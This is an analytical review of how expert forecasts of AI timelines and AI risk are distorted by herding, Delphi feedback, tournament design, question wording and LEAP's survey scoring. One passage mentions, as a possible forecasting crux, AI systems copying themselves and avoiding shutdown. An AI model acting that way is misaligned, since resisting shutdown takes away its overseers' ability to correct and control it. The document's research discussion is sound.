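Diversity here means the average squared distance between the individual forecasts and the group's average. For example, say a company earns 100 cents a share. Two people forecast 94 and 108 without seeing anyone else's forecasts, and two others forecast 98 and 106 after seeing other people's. The second pair's individual forecasts are more accurate, with an average squared error of 20 against 50. But the first pair's average is closer, at 101 against 102, because their forecasts are more diverse, at 49 against 16.

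Diversity falls because early forecasts influence later ones. In a model from Da and Huang's 2015 draft, people forecast in turn, each combining private evidence with the average forecast so far. Suppose three people have equally good, independent evidence, and the second and third give equal weight to their own evidence and to the average. The first person's evidence then gets 62.5% of the weight in the final average, and the third person's gets only 17%. Seeing the earlier forecasts makes the third person's expected squared error 59% lower than if they had used only their private evidence. But the expected squared error of the group's average is 39% higher than if all three had forecast without seeing each other's forecasts. Da and Huang call this behaviour herding, although the third person may be trying to be accurate.

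Estimize users also moved their forecasts more towards the crowd's when the crowd included people whose forecasts many others had viewed, even though those people were no more accurate than anyone else. If well-known AI researchers have a similar influence on their colleagues, a mistake by one of them could spread through a whole survey.

The comparison above doesn't establish cause and effect, because users who chose to look might have had less evidence of their own. In mid-2015 Estimize let Da and Huang run an experiment. They chose companies at random, then hid Estimize's current average and all the individual forecasts from a random selection of users. These blind users could still see past earnings and the average forecast of Wall Street analysts. Da and Huang paired each blind forecast with the one closest in time, within 24 hours, from someone who could see everything. They kept the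 103 announcements that had at least 15 pairs.

People who could see everything made individually better forecasts, by about 0.2 cents, and their forecasts were 11% less spread out. But the average of the blind forecasts was more accurate in 62 of the 103 announcements. Da and Huang report a p-value below 0.0001, which looks too small. If each announcement were a fair coin toss, the blind average would win at least 62 times about 2% of the time. The effect is probably real but modest, and hiding the crowd's forecasts made the average worse in about 40% of cases.

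In the pilot, which covered 13 of these companies, users gave a blind forecast, then immediately saw the hidden information and could revise their forecast. The average blind forecast was more accurate than the average revised one for ten companies, less accurate for two, and equally accurate for one. But the median gap between the two averages was only a quarter of a cent, and for Apple it was a hundredth of a cent.

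This convinced Estimize, which since November 2015 has hidden other people's forecasts until a user enters one. The company told users that their own estimate might be less accurate than their peers' average but would improve the consensus. Over the following year, Estimize's average beat the Wall Street average 64% of the time, up from 57% before the experiment. The switch was not randomised, so other changes could have contributed. The improvement was smaller, from 62% to 67%, for companies with more than 30 forecasts.

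Blind entry would probably help less with forecasts of AGI than with forecasts of a company's sales. It works by preserving evidence that only one person has, and a customer or employee of a company may well know something about its sales that others don't. Some AI researchers have evidence of that kind, but many base their forecasts on public results. They have also already heard other people's dates, which blind entry can't undo.

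### Following the crowd without a reputation to protect

Forecasters also follow each other for reasons other than reputation. ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim, surveys financial professionals every month and publishes their average forecast but never the individual ones. Rangvid, Schmeling and Schrimpf (2009), in *Higher-Order Beliefs Among Professional Stock Market Forecasters*, studied 453 of these professionals' forecasts, made between 1991 and 2008, of whether share prices would rise, fall or stay the same over six months. When the previous average became more optimistic by two standard deviations, an individual became about 14 percentage points more likely to predict a rise in US shares, compared with a normal rate of 39%.

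Rangvid and colleagues rule out the concern for reputation that affects named forecasters, because outsiders couldn't judge the individual forecasts. They argue instead that share prices depend on what other investors believe, so following the average makes sense even if the others know nothing about companies. Portfolio managers, whose pay often depends on beating the market, followed the average more than most, and so did younger forecasters. This explanation doesn't apply well to AGI, because its arrival depends much more on research than on opinion, although optimism does attract investment. The forecasters may also have been responding to the same news that had moved the previous average, which would look much like following it.

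In *Peer Effects in Macroeconomic Expectations*, Dräger, Gründler and Potrafke (2025) asked economists in 135 countries in June 2022 to forecast that year's inflation in the country where they worked. Before the economists answered, the survey randomly showed some of them the average forecast of economists in their region, some the world average and others nothing. Each extra percentage point in the regional average raised the forecasts of the economists who saw it by about 0.17 points. Three months later, the effect was still about 40% as large.

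Seeing the regional average also seemed to make individuals more accurate, with an average error of 27% compared with 39% in the control group. Another group saw only the share of regional colleagues who considered low inflation the top economic priority. Their average error was 23%, so people don't seem to need a forecast to copy in order to improve. Dräger and colleagues compared individuals' errors and didn't test whether the group's average became more accurate, though it was the group's average that got worse in the Estimize experiment.

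Professional forecasters may even pay too little attention to one another. *Inefficient Use of Competitors' Forecasts?* (Reslow, 2019) found that they underuse their competitors' information when forecasting economic growth and inflation, though they pay more attention to it as the period being forecast gets closer. Like exaggeration, underusing this information makes individual forecasts worse but may improve their average.

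A newer ZEW experiment tests the narrower effect of learning where one's forecast ranks in the group. *Frictions in Forecasting* (Hack, Pavlova and Rostam-Afschar, 2025) describes the design, which was planned for the November 2025 survey with an expected 120 to 150 participants. The results are not yet public. All participants see their own previous forecast of German growth and the group's average, and a random half also learn what share of forecasters had given a lower number. Since both halves know the average, any difference between them must come from knowing their rank.

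Someone who learns that their forecast was higher than 95% of their colleagues' may move towards the average because they dislike standing out, or because they now think their colleagues agree closely and so trust the average more. To show that people move because they dislike standing out, the experiment would also need to measure how closely they think their colleagues agree.

### Delphi: showing the forecasts but hiding the names

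Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to let experts learn from one another without the social pressure of a meeting. A typical Delphi study works like this:

1. The organiser sends every expert the same question, and each answers privately, often with reasons.
2. The organiser calculates the median and the range that contains the middle half of the answers, then sends these to everyone without names. The summary may include the reasons as well.
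3. The experts reconsider and answer again. The organiser often asks people outside the middle range to explain why they disagree.
4. The organiser repeats the process until the answers stop moving much, usually after two to four rounds, and reports the final median.

The first round is blind, as on Estimize, but the published result comes from the last round, after participants have seen each other's answers. If the Estimize result held everywhere, the first-round median would usually be more accurate than the published result.

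Most of the evidence on Delphi, however, suggests that seeing other people's forecasts helps. *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999), a review by Gene Rowe and George Wright, found that Delphi groups were more accurate than simple averages of separate answers in twelve studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one, and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured ways of running a group. They also warned that the laboratory versions often differed a good deal from the original method, for example by using students instead of experts.

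Delphi's results probably differ from Estimize's partly because Delphi can pass on reasons. Suppose nine experts expect AGI in 2045 and a tenth expects it in 2032 because of a result the others haven't seen. If the organiser shows only the median, the tenth expert may drift towards 2045, removing useful evidence from the final figure. If the organiser also circulates the result, the other nine can move towards 2032. Delphi also improves the median if the people who know least revise most. Neither mechanism guarantees an improvement, and counting the studies in which each method did better doesn't show whether the gains were large.

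People can come to agree without becoming more accurate, though Delphi organisers sometimes treat agreement as a sign of success. In a 2000 study by Hofer and colleagues, pairs of reviewers rated the quality of medical care. Discussion made the two members of a pair agree more with each other, but not with reviewers in other pairs. If discussion had been leading reviewers to the right answer, different pairs should also have moved closer together.

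Feedback can also make people stick to their first answer. *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision* (Lukyanov, 2025) models experts who worry that changing their minds will make them look incompetent. Hearing that a colleague agrees can then encourage them to disregard new evidence that they were wrong. Under some conditions, the organiser gets the most accurate decisions by revealing only some agreements and never revealing a disagreement while the experts are revising. An expert who hears nothing then has reason to suspect disagreement, and so becomes more willing to follow the new evidence. Delphi does nearly the opposite by showing everyone the full spread of forecasts, but its anonymity should weaken the fear of looking incompetent that drives the model's result.

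### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt to make AI experts and other forecasters learn from each other was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 80 experts on various long-run risks, 32 of whom specialised in AI, and 89 superforecasters. They went through four stages:

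1. Participants forecast alone.
2. They joined teams of their own kind, so that experts discussed the questions with experts and superforecasters with superforecasters.
3. The organisers merged these into mixed teams.
4. Participants read what other teams had written and made their final forecasts.

The tournament rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for persuasive written rationales, which the organisers hoped would make other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants in 2022 could not be rewarded in time for accurate forecasts about 2100, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for questions beyond 2030. Participants gave their own forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. They scored higher the closer these predictions were to the two groups' actual forecasts.

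This method pays people to understand others' views, which should make them consider the other side. It rewards accuracy less directly, since someone could score well by knowing the superforecasters and understanding nothing about AI. According to Rose Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Hadshar suggests this may be because superforecasters are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

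After months of work, the two groups still disagreed widely. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The median chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 was 12% among AI experts and 2.1% among superforecasters.

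The design may have made it harder for people to change their minds. Experts and superforecasters had already spent weeks with their own side before they met. Some participants later recalled that they were tired by then, that they didn't have to join the discussion, and that written comment threads were a poor way to explore such complicated disagreements. About half the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out. So the lack of convergence doesn't show that people would have resisted good arguments in a long conversation.

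### Twenty-two people try again

The Forecasting Research Institute then tried a smaller, more intensive format, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In April and May 2023 it recruited 11 people who were sceptical about existential risk from AI and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The concerned participants were all experts, whom the institute found through its funder (Open Philanthropy) and the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks both groups read background material, debated online and by video call, and looked for cruxes, meaning events by 2030 that would change their minds.

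| Median answer | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI by 2100 that beats humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work | 90% | 88% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
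| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

"Existential catastrophe" included an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation as well as extinction, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the XPT's. The institute also chose people because they disagreed, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about experts in general. People chosen for their strong views are likely to drift somewhat towards the middle even without persuasion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said the main reason was the attention AI risk had started getting from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. The debate itself may therefore have closed even less of the gap than the medians suggest.

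In their answers to the other questions, both groups expected very capable AI this century and gave similar chances of severe harm (extinction, a halving of the population, or very low human well-being) over the next thousand years. They disagreed mainly about how soon that harm might come. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly and that killing everyone would be difficult even for an advanced AI. The concerned group reasoned that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

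The two groups also had trouble finding evidence that would settle the matter soon. One of the best questions they found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by an expected 1.2 points. So small an effect is partly inevitable, because participants who already expected one question to resolve most of their disagreement would disagree less to begin with.

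### Independence, stubbornness or loyalty?

Forecasters' failure to converge can be a good sign if they are each keeping independent evidence, which can make their average more accurate. But the two groups can be independent of each other even if the people within each group are not. If the 11 people in each group share the same assumptions and mostly trust the same people, their errors are correlated, and averaging all 22 forecasts may be little more accurate than averaging one from each group.

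With so few independent opinions, the choice of average matters a lot. The simple average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%. Averaging the logarithms of their odds, which gives the very low number more influence, produces 1.7%. A decision-maker cannot determine which of these figures is right by statistics alone, without some judgement about which group reasons better.

Honest people with different assumptions can also go on disagreeing after hearing all the arguments. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two rational people who start with the same beliefs cannot knowingly keep disagreeing about a probability once each knows what the other thinks. The participants did not start with the same beliefs, so his result doesn't show that anyone was irrational. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data,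 often reach very different conclusions about AI. Loyalty to an employer doesn't easily explain this, though these people may belong to different social circles.

The institute found moderate evidence that participants were not stubbornly ignoring the other side's arguments. They put in many hours and could summarise those arguments well. But people can describe an argument accurately and still give it too little weight.

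There was also a hint of group influence. For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. The institute thinks this is most likely because participants trusted their peers' judgement and would take a change of mind as a sign of surprising new evidence. Loyalty would produce the same result, because people may find it easier to change their minds after their friends have.

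Several tests could help distinguish these explanations. The easiest is to wait until 2030 and check whether participants change their forecasts as they said they would. The institute gives the example of someone who puts the risk at 25%, and would lower this to 6.2% if a particular event happened and raise it to 29.7% if it did not. If the event happens and this person stays at 25%, different starting assumptions are no longer a good explanation, unless other news has raised the forecast again.

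Stubborn forecasters should also be stubborn on ordinary questions, including those where neither group has a position to defend. Organisers could test for this by comparing each forecast with the consensus and the outcome, as researchers did with economists. The test requires many questions with known answers, and forecasters who are overconfident about AI risk might not be overconfident about benchmark scores.

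An organiser could test for loyalty by giving everyone the same short, checkable argument and randomly attributing it to a superforecaster or an AI expert. People who can check every step have little reason to care who wrote it, so a strong preference for arguments from their own side would suggest loyalty. The organiser could also show a random half of the final forecasts to teammates and keep the other half private. If people moved further towards the other side in private, that would mean they were exaggerating some of their disagreement in front of their own group.

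The next tournament could also randomly assign half of its participants to teams that mix experts and superforecasters from the start. If those teams converged more than teams that began with only experts or only superforecasters, the XPT's order of stages would be part of the reason its participants did not converge. The organisers should still collect everyone's blind forecasts before the teams meet. They could then check, on the questions that resolve early, whether the extra agreement had made the group's forecast more accurate.

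## How far does the wording of the question move experts' answers?

The wording of a question can change a forecaster's answer even when they answer alone and anonymously. The best evidence of this for AI comes from AI Impacts, the research project whose 2023 survey produced the 2047 forecast. It surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and gave randomly chosen groups different versions of similar questions, so large differences between the groups' answers must come from the questions.

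### The AI Impacts surveys

In October 2023 the project invited about 20,000 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals, offering each $50. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of the 2,778 who took part, about 15% of those invited. A 2024 edition exists, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* listed its results as "coming soon" in October 2025, and in early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one.

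AI Impacts asked for quick judgements in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. On the form, it promised anonymity, asked for "current best guesses" and estimated that the survey would take 15 minutes. LEAP's median expert spends about three times as long on each survey.

The survey's 15% response rate cannot explain a gap between two randomly assigned wordings, because the same mix of people received both. It could still affect the forecasts themselves if the people who replied differed from those who did not. To limit this, the organisers' invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. About 95% of those who answered a first question finished the survey. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of very advanced AI gave the same median chance of human extinction or a similar disaster, 5%, as everyone else, so worried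 researchers do not seem to have raised that figure. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to reply and tended to expect advanced AI sooner, so a full response might have produced slightly earlier dates.

### Every task or every occupation?

Some respondents forecast when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others forecast when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning machines could be built to do any job better and more cheaply than people. The organisers told both groups to consider what would be feasible, not what people would adopt, and to ignore cases like jury service, where being human is an advantage in itself.

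| Survey | Even chance that machines beat people at every task | Even chance that every occupation is automatable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

In 2023, the researchers' combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines could do all tasks by 2027, but the chance that all occupations could be automated didn't reach 10% until 2037. If an occupation is made up of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks.

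Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. Although they assigned the questions at random, the two versions differed in more than the words "task" and "occupation". Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption. Someone who expected a war or a collapse could therefore give a later date for occupations without contradicting themselves. But the disruption would have to be very likely to explain much of the gap. For example, a researcher might give full automation by 2116 an 80% chance if nothing disrupts science. To bring that down to 50%, they would have to put the chance of a disruption that prevents it at nearly 40%.

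The preceding questions also differed. Before forecasting the automation of all occupations, respondents forecast it for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. The other version of the survey first asked about narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website. Since "every" includes the hardest case, someone who has just been thinking about surgeons may give a later and perhaps better considered date than someone who has been thinking about laundry. If so, the 2047 forecast is earlier than what these researchers would believe on reflection.

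Some people may also have ignored the instruction about feasibility. The survey calls the occupations milestone "full automation of labor", which sounds like a change in the economy. Sarma and colleagues describe it as requiring economic deployment, although the question says the opposite. If they could misread the question while writing a careful review, so could a researcher with 15 minutes to spare. Other respondents may have thought of a "task" as short and well specified, or as mental work only, and of an occupation as including physical work and vaguer responsibilities.

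A cleaner experiment would change one of these features at a time. The organisers could ask some people about all occupations without first mentioning surgeons, and ask others to name the hardest task they can think of before asking them about all tasks. The organisers tested their questions by having people think aloud while answering, but the gap has appeared in all three published surveys.

The 2116 date is also less reliable than it looks. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, the last of which was usually 50 years away, or 2073. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three answers. This curve always approaches 100%, so using it assumes that everyone thinks the milestone will eventually happen. For many respondents, the forecast for 2116 therefore comes from the shape of the curve, not from an answer they gave. This may be part of the reason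 the occupations date moved by 48 years between 2022 and 2023, while the tasks date moved by only 13.

Neither date is the answer of a typical researcher. The organisers got 2047 by averaging everyone's curves and finding the year in which the average reached 50%. Suppose one researcher is certain that machines will do every task by 2040, and two others each give it a 30% chance. The average is 53%, so the group's published date would be before 2040, even though most of the group thinks it will probably take longer. Taking the median of the researchers' probabilities for each year would give a different result. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* rates the effect of switching to medians as high, but its author has very low confidence that the switch would be an improvement.

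The same analysis recommends, with moderate confidence, combining the answers about tasks and occupations, which gives a 50% chance by 2073. Most accounts of the survey quote only 2047, so a combined date is at least a fairer summary of what the researchers said. But if the researchers misunderstood one wording and the other measured their beliefs well, combining the answers would make the forecast worse.

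### A year or a probability?

There are two ways to ask someone when AI will match people at every task. You can fix a probability and ask for a year ("When will the chance reach 50%?"), or fix a year and ask for a probability ("What is the chance within 20 years?"). If *F*(*t*) is the person's probability that it happens within *t* years, the first answer gives the *t* at which *F*(*t*) = 0.5, and the second gives *F*(20). A consistent forecaster's answers would both lie on the same curve.

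In the 2023 survey, AI researchers gave earlier forecasts when asked for years than when asked for probabilities. Half of the respondents gave the years in which the chance of reaching the milestone would be 10%, 50% and 90%, and their combined forecast put the 50% chance 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities, usually for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and their combined forecast put it 34 years away. The two forecasts therefore disagree on whether AI is more likely than not to reach the milestone within 20 years. The published date of 2047, about 24 years away, combines both groups' answers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that this wording also affected the answers to every forecasting question in the 2016 survey and in its pilot studies.

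These two answers differ by 17 years, more than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. But the movement was still real, because even the later of the two 2023 forecasts, at 34 years, was sooner than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. The organisers used the same mix of wordings both times, so most of the bias from wording should cancel when the surveys are compared. The change in experts' forecasts over time is therefore better evidence than the dates themselves.

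One possible cause is that some people think the milestone may never be reached. If they are asked for the probability within 50 years, they can say 30% without dividing the other 70% between later and never. But someone who sees a 20% chance that it never happens has no correct answer when asked for the year the chance will reach 90%. They may then name a distant but ordinary-looking year, which makes their forecast too early.

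In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers when an AI system would have "subjective experience", meaning that it perceives or feels things from its own point of view (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). Some researchers gave probabilities for fixed dates, and others gave dates for fixed probabilities.

| Researchers gave | Median answers |
|---|---|
| A probability for a fixed date | 1% in 2024, 25% by 2034, 70% by 2100 |
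| A date for a fixed probability | 10% by 2030, 50% by 2050, 90% by 2100 |

The typical chance for 2100 was thus 70% under one wording and 90% under the other. People who had to give a date couldn't choose "never", and Dreksler and colleagues warn that this may have made their forecasts earlier and less reliable. Asked separately for the chance that AI will never have subjective experience, the researchers gave a median of 10% and an average of 29%. Anyone who put that chance above 10% had no honest answer when asked for the date by which the chance of subjective experience reaches 90%, and this may have applied to up to half of the researchers.

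However, Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and found no significant difference between the two wordings in the year at which forecasts reached 50%. The test appears to pool the researchers with 825 members of the American public who took the same survey, so it could have missed an effect specific to researchers. The fixed dates also extended to 2100, which may have made it easier to fit curves that agreed in the middle. The result still suggests that the two formats don't always produce the twofold gap found in the AI Impacts survey.

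In this survey, the choice between reporting the median and the mean made a bigger difference than the wording of the question. The researchers' median date for a 50% chance was 2050, but their mean date was 2101 because a few people gave dates centuries away.

Nobody yet knows which format gives more accurate dates for advanced AI. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* compares the formats using simulations and data from 1,147 people who completed five surveys of ordinary forecasting questions. Questions that fix the probability appear to measure a person's forecasting skill more consistently, which helps identify good forecasters. But a format can rank people consistently and still bias all their forecasts in the same direction.

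### Percentages and odds

Experts' answers about extinction moved much less than their dates when AI Impacts changed the wording. In 2023 each respondent answered one of three versions:

- The chance that AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment": 47% of respondents put it at 10% or more.
- The chance that people's inability to control AI causes it: 51%.
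- The chance that AI advances cause it within the next 100 years: 41%.

The second version describes only one way the first could come true, so it cannot be more probable. Yet its median answer was 10%, compared with 5% for the broader version. This apparent inconsistency is mostly due to rounding. Many people answer 5% or 10% and few answer 7%, so a small shift in opinion can double the median. The underlying gap, between 47% and 51% of respondents, is small enough to be due to chance.

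All three versions asked for a percentage, though, and changing that format produced the largest wording effect in this literature. Alongside the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public about the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100. One group answered with a percentage, and its median was 5%. Another group first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Its median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

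Nobody ran this test on AI experts or superforecasters. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity below the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, expected a smaller effect on both groups, because most of the experts had already formed views on the risks and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. A critic replied that a smaller effect could still be large, given the size of the original one. If asking for odds lowered the experts' answers by a factor of only 100, the XPT's median of 3% for extinction from AI would become 0.03%.

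The institute also asked for odds instead of percentages and changed the examples at the same time, so either change, or both, might have caused the drop. The lightning example helps people picture a small probability, but it may also suggest that the right answer is small. Asking for a percentage may push answers up by drawing people towards whole numbers between 1 and 99. To separate the two effects, an organiser could ask some people for percentages with the same rare examples, and others for odds with familiar examples, such as a 1 in 2 chance of tails.

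According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people may also misread odds, thinking a 1 in 700 chance is higher than a 1 in 500 chance because 700 is the bigger number. A survey respondent who made this mistake could write a larger number to express more worry, and so report a smaller risk.

AI Impacts doubts that its respondents say 5% when they mean something tiny. Someone whose estimate is one in a million, but who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would naturally enter 0 or 1. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be odd if those who said 20% meant it but those who said 5% meant almost nothing. People who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher numbers, though you might expect them to have come across rare events for comparison and lowered their estimates.

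These are good reasons to think the experts' median is not 750,000 times too high, but weaker reasons to think it is not five times too high. The argument about whole numbers applies only to people who already have a small number in mind, and many respondents may have none until the question suggests a range. The difference between 1% and 5% also matters for policy.

Paying for accuracy won't solve this problem. Under the Brier score, someone who believes the probability is 1 in 15 million expects to lose only 0.0025 points by reporting 5%, and 0.0001 by reporting 1%. Organisers would need thousands of such questions to show who was well calibrated, and no one can settle a question about extinction with a score and a payment. Organisers can at least ask for very small probabilities both as percentages and as "1 in X", and show respondents what each answer means in the other form. If someone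 says 5%, organisers could ask whether they really mean 1 in 20.

### How LEAP asks its questions

LEAP tries to avoid some of these difficulties by asking fewer people for more careful answers. When Murphy and colleagues reported its first results in 2025, it had 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. The organisers invite people policymakers might consult, rather than everyone who has published at a conference. They also put the questions to superforecasters and members of the public. The first surveys ran in monthly waves from June 2025.

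Many of the questions ask for a median, a 25th percentile and a 75th percentile. For example, the median expert's forecast for the share of work hours assisted by AI in 2030 was 18%, with a 25th percentile of 9%, which means a 75% chance that the share will be at least 9%. This format fixes the probabilities and asks for quantities, so it avoids having to choose a few dates or thresholds that might suggest an answer. It also shows how unsure each person is. Murphy and colleagues calculate that 49% of the variation in forecasts comes from uncertainty within individuals and 51% from disagreement between them, so a chart showing only each expert's best guess would leave out about half of the variation.

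Panellists also explain their forecasts in writing. The experts wrote more than 460,000 words in the first three surveys, averaging 92 words per explanation. Superforecasters wrote more than 100 words in 47% of their explanations, compared with 25% for the experts. These explanations let the organisers check how panellists understood a question. The organisers left one question, about students' use of AI, out of their analysis because of "substantial misinterpretation".

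Most LEAP questions have an answer that somebody can look up later. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when, by METR's measurements, an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. These groups may disagree about what such a system could do for the economy, but they were all forecasting the same measurement. Questions about AI progress as a whole are harder to write.

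### What does "23% rapid progress" mean?

In LEAP's first results, experts expected, on average, that 23% of LEAP's own panel would choose "rapid" in 2030. Like the report, the institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP* (2025), originally presented this figure as the chance of rapid progress. Yarrow Bouchard objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) that a share of votes is not a probability. If everyone expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning the election is much higher than 55%.

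In titotal's example, a person who gives rapid progress a 23% chance gives a 36% chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice. But LEAP asked for the expected share, which requires a different calculation. Suppose the panel has 57 people, and the forecaster thinks 49 of them will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid (a 23% chance) and 13 will choose it if progress is not (a 77% chance).

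LEAP scores these answers by squared error. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average outcome:

0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13 = 21.3

The best answer is therefore about 21 of the 57 panellists, or 37%. titotal's post gives 20, or 35%, which is slightly too low. If LEAP scored by the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, the best answer would be the median outcome, which is 13 panellists, or 23%. This matches the forecaster's belief about rapid progress only by coincidence. The best answer depends on the scoring rule, and few people would work this out in the middle of a survey that has three and a half pages of description for this one question.

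You can also work backwards from the answer to the belief. Say the forecaster expects a share *a* of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and a share *b* if it is not. If *p* is the chance of rapid progress, the expected share is *s* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*, which gives

*p* = (*s* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

An answer of 23% can therefore stand for very different beliefs:

| Expected share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Expected share if it is not | Chance of rapid progress implied by an answer of 23% |
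|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 70% | 10% | 22% |
| 60% | 0% | 38% |
| 86% | 23% | Less than 1% |

The last row assumes the same view of the panel as titotal's example. An expert who held that view, understood the question and answered 23% would have to think rapid progress almost impossible. LEAP did not ask its experts how they expected the panel to vote in each case, so nobody can confidently convert their answers into probabilities.

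Bouchard gives the example of asking what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted. An eruption is obvious, so the true answer will be close to 0% or 100%. Someone who thinks an eruption has a 51% chance might reasonably answer 100%, because that outcome is more likely. But if the organiser scores answers by squared error, their best answer is their own probability, 51%. The method therefore works when everyone will agree about what happened and respondents understand how they will be scored. "Rapid progress" is vague enough that panellists may well disagree about it in 2030.

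### Why ask people to predict a vote?

Connacher Murphy, one of LEAP's authors, defended the question in a reply to Bouchard, saying it lets the organisers reward accuracy. There may never be an agreed answer to whether AI progress was rapid, but in 2030 the organisers can count the panel's votes, see which groups forecast well, and pay the people who did. If they had asked only for the chance of rapid progress, they would have had no objective way to score the answers.

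There is some evidence that asking people to predict other forecasters' answers can produce accurate forecasts. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned some people to do this and others to predict events under a proper scoring rule. The two groups were equally accurate, and both were more accurate than a control group. But the study used events whose outcomes could be checked. On the LEAP question, people have to predict a vote five years away, on a subject where experts may disagree even about how to describe the outcome correctly.

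People can also be wrong about their colleagues' views. Dreksler and colleagues asked researchers and the public to predict their own group's forecasts, and both tended to expect earlier forecasts than the group gave. Both groups were accurate, however, when they predicted dates for a fixed probability. If LEAP's experts similarly overestimate their colleagues' excitement about AI, their answers will exaggerate the chance of rapid progress even if they understand the question.

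Ezra Karger, who also works on LEAP, argues that the question helps because a stubborn panellist, who will call progress rapid whatever happens, can still give a useful forecast of how everyone else will vote. That is a fair point, but the answer mixes the panellist's beliefs about AI with their beliefs about the panel. Two people may both predict that half of the panel will choose "rapid" for different reasons. One may think that rapid progress has an even chance and that the panel will recognise it, while the other thinks the panel will vote more or less at random.

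titotal's remedy is to ask for both. Panellists would first give their own probability for each scenario, which nobody can score, then forecast the panel's most common choice and how many people would agree with them if they turned out to be right. The forecasts of the vote would provide the accountability that LEAP wants, and readers would still learn what the experts believe. The price is a longer survey. For a question that the institute used as a headline result, though, a few more minutes seem well worth it. The other findings in the LEAP report mostly don't depend on this question, which was one of 18.

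### Can the choice of scenarios suggest an answer?

Bouchard's original objection was that even the slow scenario described a great deal of progress. In it, AI in 2030 can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, make a three-minute song as good as a major label's, and load a dishwasher in some homes. Bouchard wanted an option in which AI hardly improved. If the slowest option is ambitious, people may take it as a sign of what informed people consider slow and raise their own expectations, an effect called anchoring.

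Murphy replied that panellists choose the "best matching" scenario, so "slow" also covers anything slower. The instructions said that reasonable people might disagree with the descriptions, and other LEAP questions allow for much less progress. More scenarios would lengthen the survey and could lower the quality of the answers. Murphy also reported that some people had made the opposite complaint, that AI had already achieved the slow scenario.

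That last point helps Murphy answer the charge that the scale was tilted towards fast progress. But if one panellist thinks "slow" means a great leap and another thinks it means no change, they can give the same answer while expecting very different futures. Murphy and colleagues had tested a version of the question with a section on current abilities, which might have helped, but it would have made the survey longer.

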